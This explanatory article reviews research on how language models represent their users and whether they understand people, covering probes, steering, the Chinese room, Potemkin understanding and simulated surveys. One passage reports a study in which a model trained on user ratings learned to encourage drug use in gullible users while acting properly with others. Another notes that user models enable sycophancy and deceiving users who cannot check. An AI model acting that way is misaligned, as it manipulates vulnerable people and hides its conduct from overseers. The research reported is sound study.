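# Whether AI systems have an accurate model of the people they serve, and how to check

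## What would count as an accurate model of people?

A language model is a computer program that predicts and produces text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. When a language model advises someone or acts for them, its output depends on some picture of that person, including where they live, how much they already know, and what they want. Researchers call this picture the user model, as distinct from the language model itself. The user model forms during training, somewhere among the numbers inside a neural network, rather than being written by engineers, so only experiments can show whether it is accurate or whether it exists at all.

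When researchers say a model "believes" a user is French, they mean roughly that it treats the user as French when it answers. Philosophers dispute whether a language model can have beliefs or understand anyone, but researchers can do most of the measuring without settling that question.

### Why training rewards a picture of people

Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes how developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model receives the opening of a passage, such as an encyclopedia article, and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, its internal settings, so that the actual next token would get a higher probability another time. It repeats this over a large part of the internet.

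Although the procedure doesn't mention people, people wrote most of the text, and much of it is about other people. A lot of it is hard to predict without keeping track of who knows what and who wants what. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, unaware that he has wanted the same job for years. In the ending their model produced, David gives her a lukewarm reference. A program that mixed up what Linda knows with what David wants could have produced that ending only by luck.

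Andreas (2022) had made the general argument earlier, in *Language Models as Agent Models*, and tested it on an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 short articles without author labels and trained a small network to predict the text. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could tell the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, 89% of its output matched that author's beliefs. The network had learned to distinguish the authors because doing so made the next statement easier to predict. Real text is messier, and Andreas notes that the language models of 2022 did not infer authors this cleanly, since they contradicted themselves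 in the middle of a paragraph.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. Often developers train a second AI model to predict people's ratings and use its predictions instead. Constitutional AI, a variant from Anthropic, replaces many of the human judgements with an AI system's. The incentive to model people is much more direct at this stage than in text prediction, because a rating records how a person judged an answer.

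Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied the effects of that incentive in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Most of these users rewarded sound advice, but a few, only 2% in one version, rewarded encouragement of the harmful behavior. Those users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the users were language models and the researchers had planted the hints, the result doesn't show how many real people a commercial chatbot would single out. It does show that ratings alone can teach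 a model to distinguish between users and treat them differently, even when nobody asked for that.

Sorting users is not bad in itself, and good teachers sort their students all day. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, point out that the same picture of a user can support advice suited to their age and culture, but also flattery, bias and deception. An estimate of what the user believes helps a tutor find the mistake, but it also makes sycophancy easier, which *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) defines as deferring to a user's stated belief over an accurate answer. A model can use an estimate of how much the user can check to decide how much to explain, or how much it can mislead them without being caught. A guess at someone's gender or class from their writing style can change answers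 to questions where neither is relevant. A more accurate picture makes all of this easier, so accuracy cannot be the only requirement. Choi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that personalisation is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it.

### This person, people in general, and what people value

A model can contain three kinds of information about people. The first is about the individual user, such as that she is a nurse, lives in Lyon and has never heard of compound interest. The second is about the opinions and habits of whole populations. The third is about what people value, meaning how they would judge an outcome. A system needs this third kind whenever it has to act for someone without detailed instructions. AI safety researchers call the problem of obtaining a usable function that evaluates outcomes as people would "value identification".

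Success with one of these is weak evidence of success with the others. On people in general, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that four language models only weakly tracked how societies differ in what they find acceptable. The correlation across societies was below 0.30 for 49% to 66% of the everyday situations tested, depending on the model. The same models might still be accurate about one Brazilian woman who has spent ten minutes describing her family to them.

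The opposite mistake, taking a model of the average person for a model of the individual, is easier to make. Psychologists who study first impressions distinguish the two kinds of knowledge as normative and distinctive accuracy. Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, explain the difference with two imaginary people, Paige and Tyler. Paige meets Tyler briefly and judges him more creative than careless. She is probably right, but she could have made the same judgment without meeting him, because most people are more creative than careless. This is normative accuracy. Distinctive accuracy is how well she sees the ways Tyler differs from the average, for instance that he is more shy than reliable compared with most people. Human judges generally show less distinctive accuracy than normative accuracy.

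Language models can also achieve normative accuracy without knowing anything about the individual user. Choi and colleagues note that a model with no information about a user's country tends to assume the United States, which will be right for many people who write to a chatbot in English. To correct for this in their dataset, they asked the model the same question with and without a hint about the user, and kept the example only if the hint raised the probability of the right answer.

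### The Eiffel Tower and the exchange rate

Choi and colleagues open with an example in which a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, without naming the other currency. The model answers in euros, so it has apparently inferred that the user is French. Its other answers support this reading. It answers "Paris" when asked about "the capital", and if the user mentions the Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo instead of the Eiffel Tower, its answers take on a Japanese context.

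Suppose the user is a tourist from Osaka who spent yesterday in Paris, and the model believes the user is French when they are actually Japanese. Suppose also that a researcher's instrument for reading the model's internal state returns "French". That reading is correct about the model's belief but wrong about the tourist. Both facts are useful, but researchers have to check them differently. A questionnaire or a passport settles the truth about the user. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* that no outside record exists for the belief, because the thing to recover is who the model takes the user to be. Researchers have to infer it from the model's own answers, for instance by asking where the user can renew a driving licence. Choi and colleagues call a belief inferred this way a revealed belief.

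A helpful answer can also rest on a false belief about the person. For example, a tourist in Paris might want the euro rate even though the belief that led the system to give it is false.

### Activations, probes and steering

Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes at each layer while it processes a text. At each layer, every token has a list of them, often thousands long, which researchers treat as a vector and write as h. The later layers work from these vectors, so anything the model has inferred about the user can affect the answer only through them.

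A probe is a simple classifier, separate from the language model, that takes only h as input, not the text, and predicts some property, such as the user's country. Researchers train it on examples whose answers they already know. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

Steering means changing the activations while the model runs, to see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers often average the activations from conversations with apparently French users, do the same for Japanese users, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction v. They then replace the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the size of the change.

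### Four questions about one answer

Discussions of whether a model "knows" its user often treat four questions as one: whether its picture of the user is accurate, whether that picture is present inside the model, whether the model uses it, and whether it holds up in unfamiliar cases. Philosophers have proposed overlapping criteria. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) requires that an internal state representing a property carry information about it, that the system use this information in its task, and that the state be capable of misrepresenting the property. Herrmann and Levinstein, who write about belief in factual statements, require accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops Harding's condition about error, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain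 nothing by themselves. The tourist's case suggests that this disagreement is smaller than it sounds. "The model took the user for French" explains why the answer used euros whether or not the user is French, and the error matters only for explaining why the answer didn't help.

A model's belief about a user is accurate if it matches the facts about that user. "French" is right for a user who lives in Lyon and wrong for the tourist, and a researcher would need to test many users of known nationality to measure how often the model gets it right. A poor score can have several causes. Tissera and colleagues describe a scheme by the psychologist David Funder in which an accurate impression takes four steps: a person must give relevant cues, the cues must be available to the observer, and the observer must detect them and use them correctly. The Eiffel Tower cue was available, and the model evidently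 detected it but gave it too much weight, since people from everywhere visit the tower. If the tourist wrote nothing that a Parisian might not also have written, nobody could have expected the model to answer "Japanese", but it could fairly be criticized for not staying unsure or asking the user.

If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and a chatbot answers in euros, that does not prove that the model represents the user's nationality, because the word "Eiffel" may simply make "euro" more likely. Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), in their lecture *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, describe this as a choice between a world model and a word model. Their probe predicted a user's socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations with 97% accuracy, on conversations role-played by another language model. It classified a user who claimed to own a Rolls-Royce as wealthy,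 but it could have been responding only to the car. To check, they tried car brands from Kia to Rolls-Royce in two versions, one in which the user has the car and one in which someone else does. They took the comparison as support for the view that the chatbot models the user. The same check works for the Eiffel Tower. One user could write "I walk past the Eiffel Tower on my way to work" and another "my dentist has a poster of the Eiffel Tower". If a nationality probe returns "French" with equal confidence for both, it is probably detecting the mention of the tower rather than the user's nationality.

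A model may represent the user internally without using that information in its answers, and steering can test whether it does. A researcher would keep the exchange-rate question the same, push the activations from "France" towards "Japan", and check whether the answer switches to yen. Viégas and Wattenberg ran a similar test with social class, asking a chatbot how to get from Boston to Hawaii for a holiday. With the user's status set to middle, the chatbot wrote that plenty of airlines offered direct or connecting flights. With the status set to low, it wrote that no direct flights existed. If steering has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the information or the researcher may have pushed in the wrong direction. The test also works better when the researcher knows in advance what should change. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this is easy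 for grammar, where switching a noun from plural to singular should turn "are" into "is", and much harder for beliefs, which can affect behaviour in many ways. The effect of nationality on currency is nearly as easy to predict as grammar, but the effects of a belief that the user is lonely are not.

Probes, like the models they are used to study, can fail on unfamiliar cases. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined probes meant to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true. The probes scored above 80% on one set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the researchers added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A user who writes "I have never been to France and have no wish to see the Eiffel Tower" could mislead a nationality probe in the same way. Holmov and colleagues found a similar drop with probes of user models. They trained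 probes on prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user, and the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On natural conversations, where the model had to infer the same attributes from context, the scores were between 0.39 and 0.43. Probes trained on the model's beliefs in natural conversations reached about 0.7 on the same test, which shows that the information was still there. So if a probe returns "French" for the tourist from Osaka, the model may have misjudged the tourist, or the probe may have misread the model, and a researcher has to check the model's other answers to find out which.

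## Is accurate prediction the same as understanding?

Even if a chatbot guessed every user's nationality correctly and used the guess sensibly, many people would deny that it understood any of them. Others think that doing this sort of thing well enough is understanding. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) surveys the dispute among AI researchers over whether language models understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, in any humanlike sense. According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which proposes its own framework, the survey doesn't define understanding. The survey concludes that the field needs to define different modes of understanding, and that a machine's may differ from a person's.

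The positions are easier to compare using one case. Ruth's husband has died after six years of dementia. She has told a friend that she feels mostly relieved and is ashamed of it. The friend tells a chatbot this and asks for help with a condolence letter. The chatbot can correctly explain that the letter should be sent soon, use the dead man's name, share a memory and never begin a sentence with "at least". A letter can follow all of this advice and still be wrong for Ruth, for instance by offering sympathy for the shock of losing him so suddenly.

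### The room and the octopus

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes against the rule book and passes out characters that Chinese readers take for sensible answers, all without understanding any Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* traces the argument to two claims, that brains cause minds and that syntax (rules for handling symbols) isn't enough for semantics (what the symbols mean).

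The best-known reply is that the man is only one part, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. It is hard to think of an experiment that would settle this. He meant the argument to cover any computer simulation of mental life, so he wouldn't count even a perfect letter to Ruth as evidence of understanding. He would want evidence that the machine had the causal powers of a brain. But he was arguing against the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands, and he didn't object to computers as tools. He could accept every measurement of a chatbot's picture of Ruth and object only to calling that picture understanding.

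Bender and Koller (2020) make a narrower argument in *Climbing towards NLU*. They argue that a system trained only on language cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between a piece of language and what its speaker intends to communicate. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and talk by undersea telegraph. A brilliant octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what she can do with only some sticks, the octopus has no useful advice, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to.

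Unlike Searle's argument, this one leads to the prediction that imitation will fail in new situations. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears, but unlike the octopus, they have read a great deal about them. The argument also applies only partly to chatbots, because it covers systems trained only to predict text. In post-training, developers use human ratings, which connect a text with its effect on a reader, and many models also learn from images. The octopus problem still applies to Ruth's case, because stock condolence letters are common but far fewer people have written to a widow who feels relieved. On Bender and Koller's definition, a letter that does what the friend means it to do in a case the stock letters don't cover would be strong evidence of understanding.

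### Understanding as predictability

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett described predicting a system's behaviour by assuming it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, then working out what it would be rational for it to do. This works on people, and on chess computers, whose moves would be hopeless to predict from their circuitry. Dennett held that if the strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and over a wide range, the system really has those beliefs, and there is no further inner fact to find. He was willing to say that even a thermostat has very minimal beliefs.

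In Ruth's case, we would attribute to the chatbot the belief that she is relieved and ashamed, and the aim of consoling her. We would then predict that it will avoid mentioning shock, perhaps write that relief is common after a long illness, and advise the friend not to say how much Ruth must miss nursing him. If such predictions keep coming true, the chatbot understands her on Dennett's account. This standard is stricter than it sounds, because the attributed belief has to predict what the chatbot writes to grieving people as well as what it explains about grief.

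The usual objection comes from another philosopher, Ned Block, who imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a vast stored table. We could predict its replies very well by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, yet most people feel that it understands nothing. If they are right, whether a system understands depends partly on how it produces its answers.

### Looking at the mechanism

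Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take that view in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, and they look for such connections inside the model at three levels. At the lowest level, the model has a concept if it has a feature, typically a direction in its activations, that brings together many different signs of one thing. At the next level, it can connect features to represent facts, and update them as the situation changes. At the highest level, it has a circuit (a small set of linked computations) that replaces many memorised facts.

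Beckmann and Queloz take their main example of a concept from Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, who found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, but it reached its strongest values only for that bridge, so it wasn't a general feature for landmarks. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge. This last step, an example of steering, matters most to Beckmann and Queloz.

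Principles are harder to find. Beckmann and Queloz point to grokking, in which a network seems to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to get unseen ones right. By several measures, the network usually becomes simpler as this happens, and it appears to have replaced its stored answers with a rule.

They don't place whole models on this scale, since one model can use a rule for one task and a shallow shortcut for another, or both at once. So the question about Ruth is which mechanism produced this particular letter. A model with the concept of relief at a death would have a feature that responds when she says "relieved", and also when she says only that she slept through the night for the first time in years. A model that tracks the facts would attach the relief to Ruth and not to her friend, much as the belief-tracking circuits researchers have found attach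 a belief to one character in a story. A principle would be something like "people ashamed of a feeling are often comforted to hear that it is common", which would help equally with a man secretly glad to have lost his job. None of these mechanisms would persuade Searle that the model understands, because a circuit is still computation.

### Defining a haiku and writing one

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tried to identify models that seem to understand concepts but don't. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. The researchers treat a grasp of a concept as a function that labels every possible example valid or invalid. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get all their haikus wrong in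 the same way. A few well-chosen questions, which the researchers call a keystone, can therefore rule out every human misunderstanding of a concept. A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers the whole keystone correctly but mislabels other examples. Exams work on people because they contain keystones, but they may not work on models, which could misunderstand concepts in ways people don't.

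To test understanding, the researchers first asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then asked each model to use the concepts it had defined correctly. When judging whether an example fitted a concept, the models were wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They failed 40% of the time when writing an example under constraints, and 40% when editing one. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

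The tasks on psychological biases come closest in this benchmark to judging a real person. The models read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and decided whether the writer showed a bias such as catastrophizing. They disagreed with the majority of experts 31% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. They were much better at inventing examples of the same biases, failing 0% to 27% of the time. A model that can write a textbook example of catastrophizing but can't recognise it in a real post has the same problem as the chatbot that knew etiquette perfectly but wrote the wrong letter for Ruth. The sample was only 40 posts, though, and experts may also disagree about whether a stranger on Reddit is catastrophizing.

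That is one of several complaints in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding even in people. The researchers also didn't test people for comparison. They gave examples of mistakes that they thought no human would make, which is weaker evidence than a measured human error rate. And they doubled the classification figures so that guessing would score 1, which makes 28% look like 0.55. The critique then also halves the other two columns, although the researchers had not doubled those. Its author still guessed that people would do better than the models.

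Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce examples of a concept and later judge those examples. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so in under 2%. Some of the incoherence may therefore be limited to older models. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on a broader automatic test, in which a model wrote related questions, answered them and graded the answers.

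The closest test of 2026 models is *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), which applies the same design to ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Five models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63% and 89% of the ordinary puzzles. Each model then had to write the rule as a program, judge examples, invent one, repair one and work backwards from an output. The models passed all five tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, the figure was 1% to 8%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score on the ordinary puzzles but passed all five tasks nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5.

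A model tested on five tasks has five chances to fail, so Beger and colleagues checked how many failures could come from repeated attempts alone. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had previously passed in full, one attempt at each of the five tasks exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for five attempts at a single task. Most of those failures therefore look like ordinary unreliability, with a smaller part due to the change of task. The researchers also stress that when a model had written a correct program, its wrong answers on other tasks agreed with that program only 21% of the time. Low agreement is to be expected, because an answer that breaks the true rule will nearly always disagree with a program that follows it. They ran most models at low reasoning effort, had no formal human comparison, and didn't retest haikus or sunk costs, and stronger models have appeared since.

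*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) suggests that such gaps arise because models learn to explain a procedure and to carry it out as separate patterns, with nothing that automatically connects them. If that is right, the gaps could occur as easily with value concepts such as fairness as with rhyme schemes.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Newton's law of gravitation explained that shape and also applied to problems unrelated to orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network is more like Kepler or Newton. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect).

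They then trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A network that had been using the law should need very few examples. They gave this one 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. In a larger version with thousands of solar systems, they took five separate samples and searched each for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. The search found a different formula each time, and none made physical sense. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. As a control, they gave a very simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

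Networks trained on records of games of Othello, a board game, chose legal moves over 99% of the time. But when researchers had them reconstruct the board, they often got pieces wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. This suggests they had learned just enough of the board to get the next move right. A chatbot might similarly retain only what it needs to know about Ruth for its next few sentences. Still, some of what the networks learned carried over to a new task. A transformer trained on the game records scored 96% at telling which colour had more pieces, against 75% for one without that training.

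In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit result depends heavily on the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting vector, so the network began with no information about which bins were close together. It never fully learned this. A circular orbit appeared in its internal map as a fuzzy cloud, and without reliable distances the network could hardly compute a force. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates with some noise added. In networks given 100 past positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). In networks given only the last two positions, probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999.

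The network with a long context learned a Keplerian model, and the one with a short context learned a Newtonian model. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, so anyone choosing between the two on accuracy alone would have picked the one that represents gravity less well. However, Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from probes. They didn't run Vafa and colleagues' test, which would check whether the Newtonian network uses the force on a new task.

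We can't infer much from either experiment about today's chatbots, which were trained on text that states Newton's law many times. Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five solar systems. They gave each model the planet's positions and ten values of the force, and asked it to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the models may not have recognised the problem, even if they could apply the law.

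### What a test needs besides accuracy

High accuracy on a familiar task can come from a stored table, a fitted ellipse or a grasp of the underlying law. The bear and orbit examples both suggest testing transfer, which is whether the model can use the same knowledge on a task it hasn't practised. With Ruth, researchers could ask the chatbot what a colleague should say on her first day back at work, rather than asking for a letter. They could also change one fact, say that her husband died in a car crash, and check that the letter changes where it should and nowhere else.

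The chatbot's explanations also have to match what it does. To check this, researchers could ask it to explain what might console Ruth, judge ten letters to her, fix a bad one and write its own. Beger and colleagues' comparison shows why researchers should also repeat a single task several times, to distinguish a mismatch between the chatbot's explanations and actions from unreliability on that task. They should have people do the same tasks too, because many people write "at least he's at peace" even though they know they shouldn't.

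Lastly, the model's representation of Ruth has to be what makes the letter right. If researchers steer that representation from relief towards shock, the letter should express sympathy for a sudden loss, while the husband's name and the friend's memories of him stay the same. Researchers would also need a version in which the relieved person is Ruth's sister, as with the Rolls-Royce that belonged to someone else. Even then, they can test only for causes they have thought of; the ellipses, for example, were found only by a second team.

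## How well do language models predict what people think and do?

Researchers can test what a language model knows about people without looking inside it. They ask it to predict how people will answer a survey, react to a leaflet or behave in a conversation, then compare its predictions with what people did. Accurate predictions don't show how the model arrived at them, but a model that can't predict people at all is unlikely to understand them.

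### How to score a prediction

Suppose 50% of people answer "yes" to a survey question, 30% answer "no" and 20% are unsure, while a model predicts 70%, 20% and 10%. Researchers often score such a prediction by its total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences:

½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2

A fifth of the answers would have to move to another option for the prediction to match. A perfect prediction would score 0. This measure ignores the order of the options, so mistaking "agree" for "strongly agree" counts as much as mistaking it for "strongly disagree". *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) therefore also uses the Wasserstein distance, which gives a larger penalty the further an answer has to move.

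Researchers can measure how well a model predicts one person by the share of that person's answers it gets right. Because people don't always give the same answers when asked again, researchers adjust the score for the person's own consistency. If a model matches 68% of a woman's answers, and she repeats only 80% of them two weeks later, they divide 68 by 80 and report a normalised accuracy of 0.85. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that a score of 1 means the model matches her answers as often as she repeats them.

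Normalising doesn't separate normative from distinctive accuracy, so a score of 0.85 doesn't show that the model predicts her distinctive answers well. A program that gave everyone the most common answer might already match 64% of hers, for a normalised accuracy of 0.80. The model would then have gained only 4 of the 16 percentage points between that program's accuracy and her own consistency.

A model that scores better on individuals can also score worse on groups. In the example above, the best guess about a stranger is "yes", which is right half the time. But if the model guesses "yes" for everyone, the simulated population has a total variation distance of 0.5 from the real one. If the model instead picks each person's answer at random in the proportions 50/30/20, the simulated population matches the real one, but only 38% of the individual guesses are right.

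### How groups answer surveys

In 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built OpinionQA, an early test of models' knowledge of groups, from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. They found that the opinions in models' answers differed from those of American demographic groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. *SimBench* (2025) combined 20 datasets to test 45 models. Larger models did better, but even the best had limited ability to predict people's responses, and models had more trouble with specific demographic groups.

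Frontier models now get much closer, at least with some help. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the national result for a question and asked how a particular group, such as people of a certain age or region, had answered. Across 1,000 predictions on new questions, the average total variation distance was 0.033, meaning that about 3 in 100 predicted answers would have to change to match the group's actual answers.

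Much of this accuracy comes from the national result, though. On a larger set of new questions, repeating that result for every group gave a distance of 0.056. Imam also checked whether models could predict the direction in which groups differ from the national result. On opinion surveys, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 got 79% to 83% of these directions right, depending on the model and prompt, with a prediction equal to the national result counting as half right. A simple statistical model that added each group's typical past difference got 77%. Imam founded a company that sells a rival system, but reports that Claude beat that system on new questions and matched its accuracy on the familiar surveys.

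### Too little variety

Models do much worse when researchers ask them to answer as each respondent in turn and then add up the answers. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), researchers gave three models six facts about each respondent and asked for that person's view on vaccines. Of the real respondents, 70% agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that every respondent would agree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted too little agreement. Both models and Gemini 3 Flash almost never chose the neutral answer.

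Researchers can detect missing variety in simulated answers by comparing their spread with that of the real ones. But a conventional statistical predictor given the same six facts also produced too narrow a spread, so some of the missing variety comes from giving each person their most likely answer, which any predictor might do, rather than from an inaccurate model of how much people's views differ.

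The best remedy is to ask models for percentages instead of single answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared the two methods on the World Values Survey, measuring error as Jensen-Shannon divergence, another distance that is 0 for identical distributions. The error was between 0.23 and 0.38 when models gave single answers, but between 0.037 and 0.046 when they estimated the whole distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) identifies the same problem. Someone who needs simulated individual respondents could ask a model for the percentages and use an ordinary program to draw from them at random.

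Post-training is probably part of the cause. SimBench found a trade-off between standard alignment training and the ability to simulate diverse opinions. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) bases the claim in its title on Psych-201, a collection of behavioural experiments with about 208,000 participants. That makes sense, since developers reward an assistant for giving one good answer, not for being undecided as often as people are.

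### What would change people's minds

A model might be able to predict what people think without being able to predict what would change their minds. Researchers measure such changes with experiments. If 40% of people who read a leaflet support a policy, compared with 35% of people who didn't read it, the leaflet's treatment effect is 5 percentage points.

In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as the participants would in 70 survey experiments on Americans, with and without each treatment, and used the difference as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the 469 real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, put the correlation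 at 0.85.

Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their sizes wrong. If the real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is twice the real effect. GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. It may also have been weaker on interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. According to *The AI interviewer*, another team used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

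The best evidence for current models comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave models researchers' published plans for economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked the models to predict the effects directly rather than play participants. On 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the outcome varies between people), compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect from the other papers.

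Many interventions do very little, so a forecaster who always predicted no effect would often be nearly right. Astra also beat that strategy, with a mean squared error of 0.021 against 0.040. GPT-5.1 scored 0.030, so newer models have improved. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the true effect 80% of the time, and about 80% of the true effects fell inside them, so the ranges were a useful guide to how uncertain the forecasts were.

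*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) found a much worse result with three older, smaller models. The models simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour. Their predictions of individuals' answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, almost as good as ordinary regression, which was off by about 23. Their predictions of treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for regression.

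Predicting people's answers and predicting how a leaflet changes them are separate skills, because errors can cancel. A model that puts everyone 10 points too high, with and without the leaflet, gets the leaflet's effect exactly right, while a model with small errors in opposite directions may get the effect badly wrong. GPT-4o-mini also tied what people do too closely to what they believe. The correlation between belief in climate change and action on it was only 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 among simulated ones. When Li and Ji showed the models examples from similar respondents, predictions of individual answers became more accurate, but predictions of effects became less accurate in 8 of 9 comparisons.

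Li and Ji's result is compatible with Vivalt's, since her models were far newer and forecast the effects without role-playing as people. But their result means that a company can't trust its simulated customers to predict the response to a new price just because they matched last year's survey.

### Centaur

Another approach is to train a model directly on human behaviour. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Given the transcript of an experiment, including the participant's choices so far, Centaur predicts the participant's next choice.

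Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants who were not in its training data. They scored it by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the choice a person made. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks 0.56. This means Centaur gave the real choice a typical probability of roughly 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur also did well when the story around a task changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and on logical reasoning, which was not in its training data.

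Critics soon asked whether Centaur's predictions depended on the tasks at all. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can use these habits to predict choices without information about the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that Centaur beat the psychologists' models even without a task description. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when the researchers removed the history of choices.

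In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. Given only the sequence of choices, Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on two of the tasks. When the instructions were replaced with one to always choose the letter J, Centaur still predicted people's real choices and beat those models on all four.

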